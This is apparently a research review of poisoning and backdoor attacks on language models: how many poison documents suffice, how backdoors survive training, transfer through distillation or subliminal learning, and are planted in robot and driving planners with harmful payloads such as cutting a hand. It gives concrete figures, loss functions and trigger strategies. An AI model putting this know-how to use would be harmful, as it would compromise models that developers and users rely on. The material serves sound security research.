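For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and ran each combination of model size, data amount and poison count three times, which gave 72 models.

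The payload was again gibberish. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 in every model by the end of training.

A poisoned document had about 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them come to

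$$
250\times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000\ \text{tokens}
$$

The table gives the poisoning rate for each training set and, in the last column, the number of such documents an attacker would need for the 0.1% rate that Zhang and colleagues used:

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
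| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

If success depended on the share, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

The experiment shows only that the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents. It could have risen from 110 documents in the smallest model to 240 in the largest without changing the results. Even then, it would have little more than doubled while the training data grew nearly 22-fold.

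Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a similar threshold. Souly's attack failed with 168,000 poisoned tokens and worked with 420,000. Zhang and colleagues found a threshold between 100,000 and one million, although they measured it after further training on clean data.

A constant count could also come from two effects that cancel out, if extra clean text dilutes the poison but larger models learn from fewer examples. The runs with half and double the data help to check this. Varying the data fourfold for the same model had little effect on the backdoor. The backdoor also worked in two models of different sizes trained on similar amounts of text, the 600-million-parameter model in its longest run (24 billion tokens) and the 2-billion-parameter model in its shortest (20 billion). Souly and colleagues did not vary the data separately for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, so some cancellation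 remains possible there.

### Does the finding hold for another payload?

Gibberish is an easy payload, like the ruined answers in Wan's second experiment. It is also convenient for researchers because they can measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests would be undetectable at that stage, because a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway.

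Souly and colleagues therefore also tried a payload that requires coherent text, a switch from English to German. They took a published copy of the open model Pythia 6.9B, saved halfway through its training, and resumed training with poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates (ASRs), even though those with lower poisoning rates had seen more clean text.

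How the poison was distributed mattered somewhat. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned examples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data to learn the backdoor.

In another test, they trained three saved copies of Pythia on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. Each copy had a high attack success rate (ASR) after four batches, whether it had already been trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000. At 1,024 sequences per batch, four batches contain 4,096 poisoned examples, so the figure of 250 applies to one payload with the poison spread thinly over the whole training run, not to poisoning in general.

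### How long does the backdoor last?

When Souly and colleagues continued Pythia's pretraining on clean text, the attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly. In one test, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. How fast the ASR fell also depended on how they had mixed in the poison, even when it had started near 100%. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps.

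Training on clean data also made the backdoor more precise. Phrases that resembled the trigger quickly became less likely to set it off, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. An owner who tests only the finished model would therefore be less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They ran a simplified version on Pythia, using 2,000 examples in which the user writes in German and the model replies in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero, but the examples trained directly against the payload, as if the developer knew the backdoor would make the model write German. Zhang's gibberish backdoor survived training that didn't target it.

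### Is it the same in fine-tuning?

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with compliance with harmful requests as the payload. They varied the total number of examples n from 1,000 to 100,000 and fitted a formula to the ASR for β poisoned examples:

$$
\text{ASR}(\beta,n)=0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}
$$

According to this formula, reaching an ASR of 80% takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 (3%) and about 34 in a set of 100,000 (0.034%). Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could produce a different equation, so the formula summarises their experiments and is not a general law.

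They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the switch to German, reaching an attack success rate (ASR) above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. Cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% attack success rate (ASR) from 20 to 90. The order of the data mattered too. When all the poison came first, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the ASR in Llama almost to zero. The number of poisoned examples is therefore a good predictor of ASR only when the training settings stay the same and the poison is spread evenly.

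*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that clean data can help a model learn a poisoned behaviour, in this case answering in German when a person has a particular name. Qwen3-8B did not learn this from 5,000 poisoned examples alone, even after ten passes through them, but did when the training set also contained clean examples. With 1,500 poisoned examples, the highest rate of the behaviour in each run was between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data tested, up to 400,000 examples. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the behaviour once the average batch held less than one poisoned example.

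As in Souly's results, a large enough number of poisoned examples withstood heavy dilution. But with 100,000 clean examples, the effect disappeared when that number fell from 500 to 400, even though 50 to 90 were enough for GPT-3.5. The threshold evidently depends a lot on the behaviour and the training setup.

### Later tests with slanted text

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*) trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor. The poisoning used no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. At a fixed share of poisoned tokens, the slant was roughly stable across model sizes, especially when that share was higher.

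Their numbers also fit the idea that the count matters. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, which makes it possible to work out how many poisoned tokens each one saw. The table lists some of their results in that order. The last column shows how much more often the poisoned model preferred the attacker's company than a clean model of the same size did:

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Share of the data | Shift |
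|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 points |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 0.01% | 16.0 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | 19.0 points |

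The models with 65 and 709 million parameters shifted by similar amounts when trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens, although the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. Beyond about 2.6 million poisoned tokens, adding more made little difference. At the 0.1% rate, even the smallest model was trained on that many, which explains why the slant looked stable across model sizes.

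Clean instruction tuning removed more of the slant from the larger models. At the 0.1% poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the largest about 14%. A later paper, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite with a triggered payload. After poisoned pretraining and a full course of clean training, the attack success rate increased with model size across the range tested, 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The type of payload may explain the difference, since ordinary training data can correct a general preference but rarely contains a trigger.

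### Can 250 documents reach the training data?

An attacker can post text on the web, but a developer may discard it before training. Graf and colleagues simulated this by inserting public comments into web pages and applying a published set of data filters. They estimated that 3.4% of pages had comments, that 72% of the inserted comments survived text extraction, and that 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters. Multiplying these rates gives an attempt on a random page about a 0.13% chance of success. Getting 250 pages into the data would take roughly 190,000 attempts, which they consider feasible with automated posting.

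The comparison with Souly's 250 documents makes the attack look easier than it is, however. Graf's comments averaged 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text is what matters, 250 short comments are far too few. Graf and colleagues also found that rewriting the training text with a language model, as some developers do to improve its quality, removed the gibberish but left about two thirds of the slanted claims.

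### Where the share still matters

The share of poisoned data remains important for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a model's perplexity on clean text rises when a share ε of its training data is corrupted. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

$$
\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}
$$

where C and a depend on the model's size and on how far its training has progressed. If a were 1, adding clean data until the poison's share fell to a twentieth would cut the damage to a twentieth as well. Dilution can therefore protect a model's ordinary performance while doing little against a backdoor.

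### How far do these results extend?

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning becomes easier as models grow, because the attacker's task stays the same while developers collect text from more places. Their evidence supports this for backdoors that make a model produce gibberish, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* objects that the largest of these models is far smaller than today's leading ones, and that the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model to find and send out private data.

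Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex behaviour needs more poison. Such a payload could need thousands of documents instead of 250 and still need the same number at every model size. To test this for plans, a researcher would have to repeat the 72-model experiment with a payload that varies with the user's request, and measure the results once the models can write plans.

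## Can a backdoor pass from one model to another?

A large model could inherit a backdoor from a smaller one without anyone attacking it directly. The usual setting for inheritance is distillation, where a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student is normally the smaller model, though, because the developer wants to keep most of a large model's ability in one that is cheaper to run.

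*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes forms of distillation by how much access the developer has to the teacher. A developer who has only the teacher's text fine-tunes the student on its answers. A developer who has the teacher's probability for every possible next token can train the student to match those probabilities. Full access to the teacher lets the developer train the student to match its internal vectors as well.

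Probabilities pass on more than text does. If a teacher has a 3% chance of starting its answer in French, a student trained on text sees French in about three answers out of 100, while a student trained on probabilities gets the 3% in all 100. The loss for this second method is

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\Big)
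$$

Here D is the set of prompts used for distillation, y is the answer, p_T and p_θ are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token of y, and KL measures how much the two distributions differ.

The sum covers only the prompts in D. If a backdoored teacher and a clean one behave identically on all of these prompts, the loss is the same for both, and so is the resulting student. The student therefore learns nothing about what the backdoored teacher does on a trigger that never occurs in D. In practice, planting a backdoor also slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities on ordinary prompts, so only an experiment can show whether the student picks up any of the backdoor.

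### What happens to ordinary backdoors?

De Muri and colleagues took six backdoored Llama-2 models, five of them from *BackdoorLLM*, whose payload was to comply with harmful requests. They distilled each into a clean Llama-2-7B-Chat by matching probabilities on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. They then sent the students 300 harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and had a language model judge the answers:

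| Trigger | Teacher, with trigger | Student, with trigger | Student, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One odd word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Several words, any of which is enough | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase stating the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| One word, planted during training on human preferences | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

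The trigger added at most three percentage points, or nine answers out of 300, in the student models. The triggers were rare or absent in the Alpaca instructions, as the argument above requires.

Five of the teachers had weak backdoors by this measure, so their students had little to inherit. *BackdoorLLM* reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 84% for this payload on Llama-2-7B, which suggests the two groups counted harmful answers differently. The last row is more convincing, because a backdoor that worked 93% of the time in the teacher almost vanished in the student.

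Ordinary backdoors transfer poorly in classifiers too. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* that the attack success rate of ordinary word and sentence triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in students that classified product reviews.

### Can an attacker prepare for distillation?

Cheng and colleagues designed ATBA, an attack that assumes users will distil the teacher model into a student model. The attacker trains a stand-in student alongside the teacher and looks for a trigger that works on both. A user then downloads the teacher and trains a real student from it on clean data.

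They tested ATBA on film reviews, product reviews, offensive posts, false claims about Covid, and news topics, all of which are classification tasks. The averages below are calculated from their individual results, with three students for each teacher:

| Teacher | Size of the students | Average student ASR | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, 340 million parameters | 12 to 110 million | 83% | 62% and 99% |
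| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | 350 to 774 million | 81% | 62% and 100% |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 350 million to 2.7 billion | 84% | 60% and 100% |

Cheng and colleagues claim "over 80% backdoor transferability". The average was above 80%, but 16 of the 45 individual results were not. The attack worked best when the attacker had correctly guessed the student's type. With BERT-Large as the teacher, the ASR averaged 95% in students of the same type as the attacker's stand-in, 82% in DistilBERT and 74% in ALBERT, the smallest.

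It is unclear how much of this effect the student inherits from the teacher. Cheng and colleagues mention that the trigger remained effective even when the teacher was clean. They chose trigger words that appear in texts with the target label, so the words may push any classifier towards that label. When they varied how much the student learned from the teacher, the attack success rate on product reviews ranged from about 50% to 90%, with training without the teacher at the low end. The teacher seems to contribute to the effect, but the main results don't include any students trained with a clean teacher.

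*BackWeak* (2025) raises the same objection to several attacks on image models that use a stand-in student. Its analysis suggests that these attacks succeed mainly because their triggers mislead even models with no backdoor. But a backdoor whose trigger had almost no such effect also passed to students when the attacker had only fine-tuned the teacher, so students can inherit a backdoor, at least in image models.

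De Muri and colleagues designed a backdoor for text generators. It survived distillation because parts of its trigger appeared in the text that users would distil on, while the complete trigger rarely did. The teacher's answers on that text therefore looked normal, but its probabilities leaned slightly towards the payload. When the researchers removed the examples containing parts of the trigger from the distillation data, less of the backdoor passed to the student, and more passed as they put the examples back.

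The teacher was Llama-3.1-8B and the student Llama-3.2-3B. One payload was to comply with harmful requests and the other was to answer in French. The table shows the results when the attacker had prepared for Alpaca but the user might choose other data. Each cell gives the rate without the trigger, then with it:

| Data used for distillation | Harmful answers | Harmful answers, clean teacher, no trigger | French answers |
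|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 1.9%, 23.9% | 10% | 1.9%, 62.8% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 2.2%, 7.8% | 9% | 3.5%, 13.4% |
| Programming tasks | 2.3%, 8.9% | 9% | 1.9%, 50.2% |
| Maths problems | 15.8%, 24.0% | 20% | 0.2%, 10.6% |

The backdoor for French answers passed to the students more clearly than the one for harmful answers. Students of a clean teacher almost never answered in French, so nearly all of the 62.8% came from the backdoor. On conversations and programming tasks, the triggered student gave harmful answers no more often than a student of a clean teacher. The trigger did make harmful answers more frequent, but partly because the backdoored teacher had made its students safer than usual without it. Preparing the attack for several data sets at once raised the ASR for harmful answers to about 60% in the best case.

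The backdoor could also pass between model families. When it passed from Llama-2-7B to a Mistral-7B student, the ASR for French was 68.6% with the trigger and 3.3% without it. The ASR for a Llama-2 student was slightly lower, at 62.8%. Harmful compliance did not transfer as a backdoor, since the Mistral student gave harmful answers to 20.7% of requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it. This payload is hard to test on Mistral, which complied with most harmful requests in *BackdoorLLM* before any tampering.

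All of these students learned from their teachers' probabilities, and none was larger than its teacher. The results don't show whether the same backdoor would pass through the teacher's text alone, which is all that many commercial services provide.

### Can a small model pass its backdoor to a larger one?

In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) tested this direction with what they call a weak-to-strong attack. The teacher was a backdoored BERT, and the students were OPT (1.3 billion parameters), LLaMA (8 billion), Vicuna (7 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). In their scenario, the victim lacks the computing power to train the large model and pays the attacker to do it.

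The attacker wants to save computing power too, and so uses LoRA instead of training all the weights. On OPT, this made a rare-word backdoor much weaker, with an ASR of 15.5% on film reviews compared with 99.2% for full fine-tuning. The poisoned examples had correct labels, so the model could do the task without learning the trigger. To strengthen the backdoor, the attacker trains the student to minimise

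$$
\ell=\alpha\,\ell_{\text{label}}+\beta\,\overline{\big(F_s(x)-F_t(x)\big)^2}+\gamma\,\overline{\big\|H_s(x)-H_t(x)\big\|^2}
$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the poisoned data. F_s and F_t are the scores that the student and teacher give each label, H_s and H_t are their final internal vectors, and the bars denote averages. BERT's vectors are shorter than the student's, so an added layer converts them to the same length. The numbers α, β and γ weight the terms.

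Across four kinds of trigger and three data sets, the ASR averaged over the students was 29% to 85% with LoRA alone and 91% to 99% with the small teacher's help. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.6 points on the two sets of reviews. Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the loss for the rare-word attack on OPT:

| What the student learned from | Film reviews | Product reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
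| Poisoned data only | 15.7% | 28.1% | 73.1% |
| Poisoned data and the teacher's vectors | 14.1% | 27.9% | 70.6% |
| Poisoned data and the teacher's label scores | 72.3% | 34.1% | 92.1% |
| All three | 94.9% | 98.8% | 94.1% |

Matching the teacher's vectors did not help on its own, but on reviews it helped a lot when the student also matched the label scores.

A small model can thus help plant a backdoor in a model more than ten times its size. However, the student's own training data contained the trigger and the payload, and the comparison above has no control with a clean BERT as the teacher, so this isn't inheritance in the strict sense.

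An attacker who runs the training may not need the small teacher, because they can use false labels instead. The benchmark *BackdoorLLM* reports wrong-label ASRs above 95% on larger chat models with LoRA alone. In Zhao and colleagues' test with false labels, LoRA alone reached an ASR of 61% to 89% on OPT, and adding the teacher raised it to 92% to 99%.

All the main experiments were on classification. One small table covers generation, where using the teacher raised the attack success rate from 84% to 95% for summaries and from 61% to 99% for maths problems. The table doesn't show whether the payload was a fixed text. Zhao and colleagues list the choice of teacher for complex generation as a limitation.

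### Can a trait pass through unrelated data?

In some experiments, a student model picked up a trait from data that had no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a teacher model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named cats more often than before the fine-tuning when asked for its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but much less consistent in open models.

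Cloud and colleagues found that this "subliminal learning" largely depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises their explanation, which a simplified calculation can illustrate. Let both models start from the weights θ₀, and let the teacher's training change them by a small amount εΔ. On any input x, the outputs then differ by about εJΔ, where J shows how the outputs change with the weights. If the student takes one training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by about ηεJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

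$$
\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^{2}\;\ge\;0
$$

The overlap can't be negative, so imitating the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's change. If the student starts from different weights, its J differs from the teacher's and the guarantee no longer holds. If it has a different number of parameters, the teacher's change can't be added to its weights.

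The formula also suggests why a backdoor is harder to pass on than a preference for cats. A well-hidden backdoor hardly affects the outputs on ordinary inputs, so its contribution to JΔ on those inputs is close to zero. When De Muri and colleagues tested ordinary backdoors, the students inherited almost nothing, even though teacher and student both came from Llama-2. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors can pass through unrelated data. It also finds that skill at counting letters passes between copies of one Qwen model but not to a Nemotron model, which scored 9.5% compared with 9.3% for its control.

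Later work disagrees about whether a shared starting model is essential:

- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) finds no transfer of animal preferences between OLMo and Qwen in either direction.
- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student trained on a million number sequences from Qwen named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student. Each setting had only one run.
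- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* concludes that teacher and student need not share initial weights, training data, size or architecture, though transfer may work in only one direction between two models.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites work in which preferences passed between models from different families through ordinary text, which can carry more of the teacher's meaning than numbers can. A shared starting model therefore strongly helps transfer, but no longer seems strictly necessary.

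The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. With one LoRA setting, 50.4% of the students' answers mentioned wolves when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions before the user's message) as in training. With an empty system prompt, 12.9% did, compared with 8.9% before training. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, and they call it an artefact of LoRA. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* contradicts this, reporting that LoRA is not required.

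### Which routes lead from a small model to a large one?

| Route | What it requires | Evidence from small to large |
|---|---|---|
| A small teacher guides the large model's training on poisoned data | The attacker runs the training | Yes, mainly for labels |
| The large model learns from a small model's text, which contains the trigger and payload | A developer who uses the text, and enough poisoned examples | Indirect, since this is ordinary data poisoning |
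| The large model matches a small model's probabilities on clean data | Access to the probabilities, compatible vocabularies, and a trigger related to the data | None, since the students were the same size or smaller |
| The large model learns from a small model's unrelated text | Usually a shared starting model, which two sizes rarely have | Weak evidence for preferences, none for backdoors |

The text route is the most practical of these for an attacker who can't control the large model's training. A developer might use a small model to write training examples cheaply, and the large model would learn from whatever they contained. The slant in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's summaries passed to another model this way, though the two models were of similar size.

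The difficulty is getting the trigger into the prompts. Suppose a developer has a backdoored small model write 100,000 household plans. If the trigger is a rare word that no request contains, none of the plans will have the payload. If the trigger is instead a brand name that appears in 0.1% of requests, and the backdoor works 90% of the time, about 90 plans will be poisoned. That is roughly as many examples as it took to make GPT-3.5 switch to German, although a payload that has to fit each plan might need more.

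## Have backdoors been planted in robot planners?

Researchers have planted backdoors in robot planners with up to nine billion parameters, and in two commercial models of undisclosed size. The attacks nearly always worked when the trigger was a word. But most of the payloads were a fixed list of actions or a choice among a few options, so these experiments are closer to the earlier ones on labels and fixed texts than the word "planner" suggests.

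### A backdoor in the robot's soft prompt

MuTRAP, an attack first published as Robo-Troj, targets robots that share one large language model on a central server. The model stays frozen, and each robot has its own soft prompt for the kind of work it does. Al Nahian and colleagues assume that the attacker supplies the soft prompt's training data or runs the training, but can't change the robot or the server's model. To activate the backdoor later, the attacker has to get a trigger word into a request.

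Training the soft prompt means minimising

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(P_\phi\oplus x),\,y\big)\big]\;+\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(F(P_\phi\oplus x\oplus\tau),\,y_t\big)\big]
$$

F is the frozen model, x the request, y a proper plan for it, τ the trigger and y_t the payload. A small network with weights φ produces the soft prompt P_φ, and ⊕ joins the pieces of the input. Only φ changes during training. The soft prompt has 64 vectors, which for Llama-2-7B is about 262,000 numbers, compared with seven billion in the model.

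Unlike the proper plan y, the payload y_t does not depend on the request x. In the main experiments, every triggered request had the same target, a three-step plan to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. The attacker does the tailoring to the robot's environment that Al Nahian and colleagues describe, by choosing a list of actions that the robot could carry out there. The planner only has to detect the trigger and output a memorised text, as Sun's translation models did with their four malicious tokens, so in this respect the payload is more like a label than a plan.

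In another experiment, a single model had two triggers with different payloads. The second payload was a five-step plan to injure a cat. Both triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.1%. This is a harder task, but the model still only had to choose between two memorised lists.

The training data consisted of 5,000 household tasks with matching lists of actions, from a collection called VirtualHome-Env. Al Nahian and colleagues took a tenth of the tasks and made triggered copies with each of two triggers, then tested the planners on the original VirtualHome collection:

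| Model | Clean accuracy | ASR, trigger 1 | ASR, trigger 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-J-6B | 100% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 99.8% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

The 97.3% ASR gives partial credit for each step, so it doesn't measure the share of plans that contained the whole payload. That share was 91.9% if every failed plan lacked exactly one of the three steps. Al Nahian and colleagues don't report how a planner without a backdoor responds to the triggers. Such a planner would hardly ever tell the robot to cut a hand, though, so the missing comparison matters less here than for film reviews.

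Model size had no visible effect on the ASR. GPT2-Large has 774 million parameters, about a tenth as many as the largest models in the table, and its ASR was 100%. But every score was so close to the maximum that the experiment could not have revealed a small effect of size. Al Nahian and colleagues attribute the slightly lower rates of the two DeepSeek models to their ability to reason. The comparison between Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model built from it is fair, but the gap is only one to two points, and the paper doesn't show how much the ASR varies between training runs.

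Each input was also just the name of a task, such as "make coffee", so a trigger at the end made up a large part of it. A planner that also receives a description of the room and a list of objects would have to detect the trigger in a much longer text. Because VirtualHome-Env is an expanded version of VirtualHome, the test tasks were probably much like the training tasks.

Even so, MuTRAP shows that a few trained vectors can link a word to a short list of actions, at least in models more than ten times the size of T5-small. In the work on small generators, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that a rare word worked poorly as a trigger when they trained only a prefix.

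### Do trigger words from earlier attacks carry over?

Al Nahian and colleagues wanted planners with ten or twenty triggers, any of which would work, and they compared two ways of choosing the words. One was to take words from earlier attacks such as PPT and BadEdit and fill up the list with random words. The other was to select them by optimisation. They used only GPT2-Large for this test, with a poisoning rate of 1%:

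| Number of triggers | How they chose the words | ASR of the weakest trigger | Clean accuracy | False trigger rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | From earlier work and at random | 86.7% | 97.1% | 71.6% |
| 10 | By optimisation | 97.5% | 99.2% | 2.5% |
| 20 | From earlier work and at random | 84.7% | 98.5% | 40.3% |
| 20 | By optimisation | 98.1% | 99.6% | 1.6% |

Al Nahian and colleagues conclude that simply extending the existing attacks doesn't produce an effective attack with many triggers. Judged by attack success rate (ASR), that conclusion is too strong. The weakest of the ten hand-picked triggers still reached an ASR of 86.7%, although the ASR gives partial credit, so as few as 60% of the plans could have contained the whole payload.

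The greater weakness was the high false trigger rate. With ten hand-picked triggers, an unrelated word in the trigger's place set off the harmful plan about 70% of the time. A user who ended a request with an unusual word might soon discover the backdoor.

The training objective makes this kind of error likely. The clean examples end with the request, while the triggered examples add an odd word after it. No example includes a harmless odd word, so the planner isn't trained to ignore any, which was also true of Dai and Chen's film reviews. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the model learns to react to any word in that position because hand-picked triggers have nothing in common. If so, the false trigger rate should be higher with twenty unrelated triggers than with ten, but it fell from 71.6% to 40.3%. Chance differences between training runs may explain some of these results.

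This is the most direct test of whether part of an earlier method transfers to a planner, but it tests only the choice of trigger words. The training was the same in both cases, and neither case used the procedures that PPT and BadEdit use to plant a backdoor. Those attacks also typically relied on a single trigger. Al Nahian and colleagues give no false trigger rate for a planner with one hand-picked trigger, so the large number of triggers may cause the problem, rather than the move from labels to plans.

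### Does the backdoored planner still do its job?

Clean accuracy in the MuTRAP experiments only shows that harmful steps were absent. To find out whether the plans worked, Al Nahian and colleagues ran them in the VirtualHome simulator, using six tasks with roughly 65 to 128 test cases each. A plan succeeded if the objects in the house ended up in the right state. None of these requests contained a trigger:

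| Model | Average success, no backdoor | Average success, backdoored | Largest fall on one task | Largest rise on one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large | 53.2% | 56.8% | Pet cat, 76.9% to 49.2% | Read book, 33.3% to 66.7% |
| GPT-J-6B | 32.9% | 44.5% | Work on computer, 67.8% to 53.1% | Relax on sofa, 31.9% to 88.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 68.8% | 70.7% | Work on computer, 96.9% to 61.5% | Watch TV, 4.7% to 50.8% |
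| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 49.9% | 52.2% | Pet cat, 73.8% to 36.9% | Relax on sofa, 53.6% to 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.9% | 48.1% | Read book, 45.1% to 40.8% | Work on computer, 62.5% to 73.9% |

(The paper prints 37.4% as the first average for GPT-J-6B, but its six results average 32.9%.)

Al Nahian and colleagues read the similar averages as a sign that the backdoor is hard to notice. But the averages are similar because large gains and losses cancel out. Across the 30 combinations of model and task, the success rate changed by an average of 16 points, up or down. GPT2-Large's success rate rose from 0 to 27.3% at watching television and fell sharply at petting the cat.

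It isn't clear that the backdoor caused these changes, because any two soft prompts trained separately might differ as much. Training a second clean soft prompt and comparing it with the first would test this. An owner with a trusted older version could spot a tampered one by comparing their success on each task, but only if clean soft prompts vary little.

Measures of the text itself changed less. Overlap with the reference plans stayed about the same in the three models tested. Repetition of four-word sequences rose in all three, roughly doubling in GPT2-Large and GPT-J-6B, but remained rare.

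Al Nahian and colleagues also put a backdoored planner on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base, with a toy knife and a toy hand on the table. When they asked it to serve an apple and added a trigger, the plan began with three sensible steps that put the apple on a cutting board, followed by the harmful ones. The demonstration shows that the robot can carry out such a plan, but they give no success rate for it. The example suggests that the model can add the payload after the first steps of an ordinary plan, which would go slightly beyond producing a fixed text. The paper doesn't measure how often this happens.

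They tested no defences. They argue that many triggers make detection harder, because detectors tend to look for one dominant link between a trigger and a payload. That argument doesn't obviously apply to BAIT, because BAIT searches for the payload and all the triggers in the main experiments shared one. BAIT could still fail, because it works best when the payload's wording is absent from the clean data, and many harmless cooking plans begin with finding a knife.

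### Words, scenes and retrieved knowledge

An attacker who controls all of fine-tuning has more options than one limited to a soft prompt. *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie et al., 2024) presents BALD, three attacks on models that make decisions for cars and household robots. The attacker fine-tunes a model for one of these jobs and publishes it, and people download it because it does the job better than a general model.

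The attacks differ in how the trigger reaches the model:

- A word in the request activates the first kind of backdoor. The attacker needs access to the running system to insert it.
- A scene activates the second, such as a certain object in the road. The attacker can arrange the scene physically, or wait for it to occur, without touching the software.
- A retrieved note activates the third. Many systems search a database for notes on similar situations and add them to the prompt, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. The attacker adds a few notes that are factually correct but contain a trigger word. When the system encounters a matching situation, the search brings the trigger into the prompt.

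Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 through their developers' services, and LLaMA2-7B with LoRA. They used two driving tests. In a highway simulator, the model chose between two lanes by comparing the time to a collision in each. In the other, it read a description of a street scene and picked one of five actions, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and the payload was to accelerate towards an obstacle. The models wrote some reasoning before each decision, but the decision was a label from a list of two or five.

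| Trigger | Model | ASR, two lanes | ASR, street scenes | Clean accuracy, two lanes | Clean accuracy, street scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | GPT-3.5 | 100% | 100% | 99.2% | 74% |
| Word | LLaMA2-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Word | PaLM2 | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 72% |
| Scene | GPT-3.5 | 95.1% | 78% | 78.0% | 64% |
| Scene | LLaMA2-7B | 74.2% | 86% | 93.5% | 66% |
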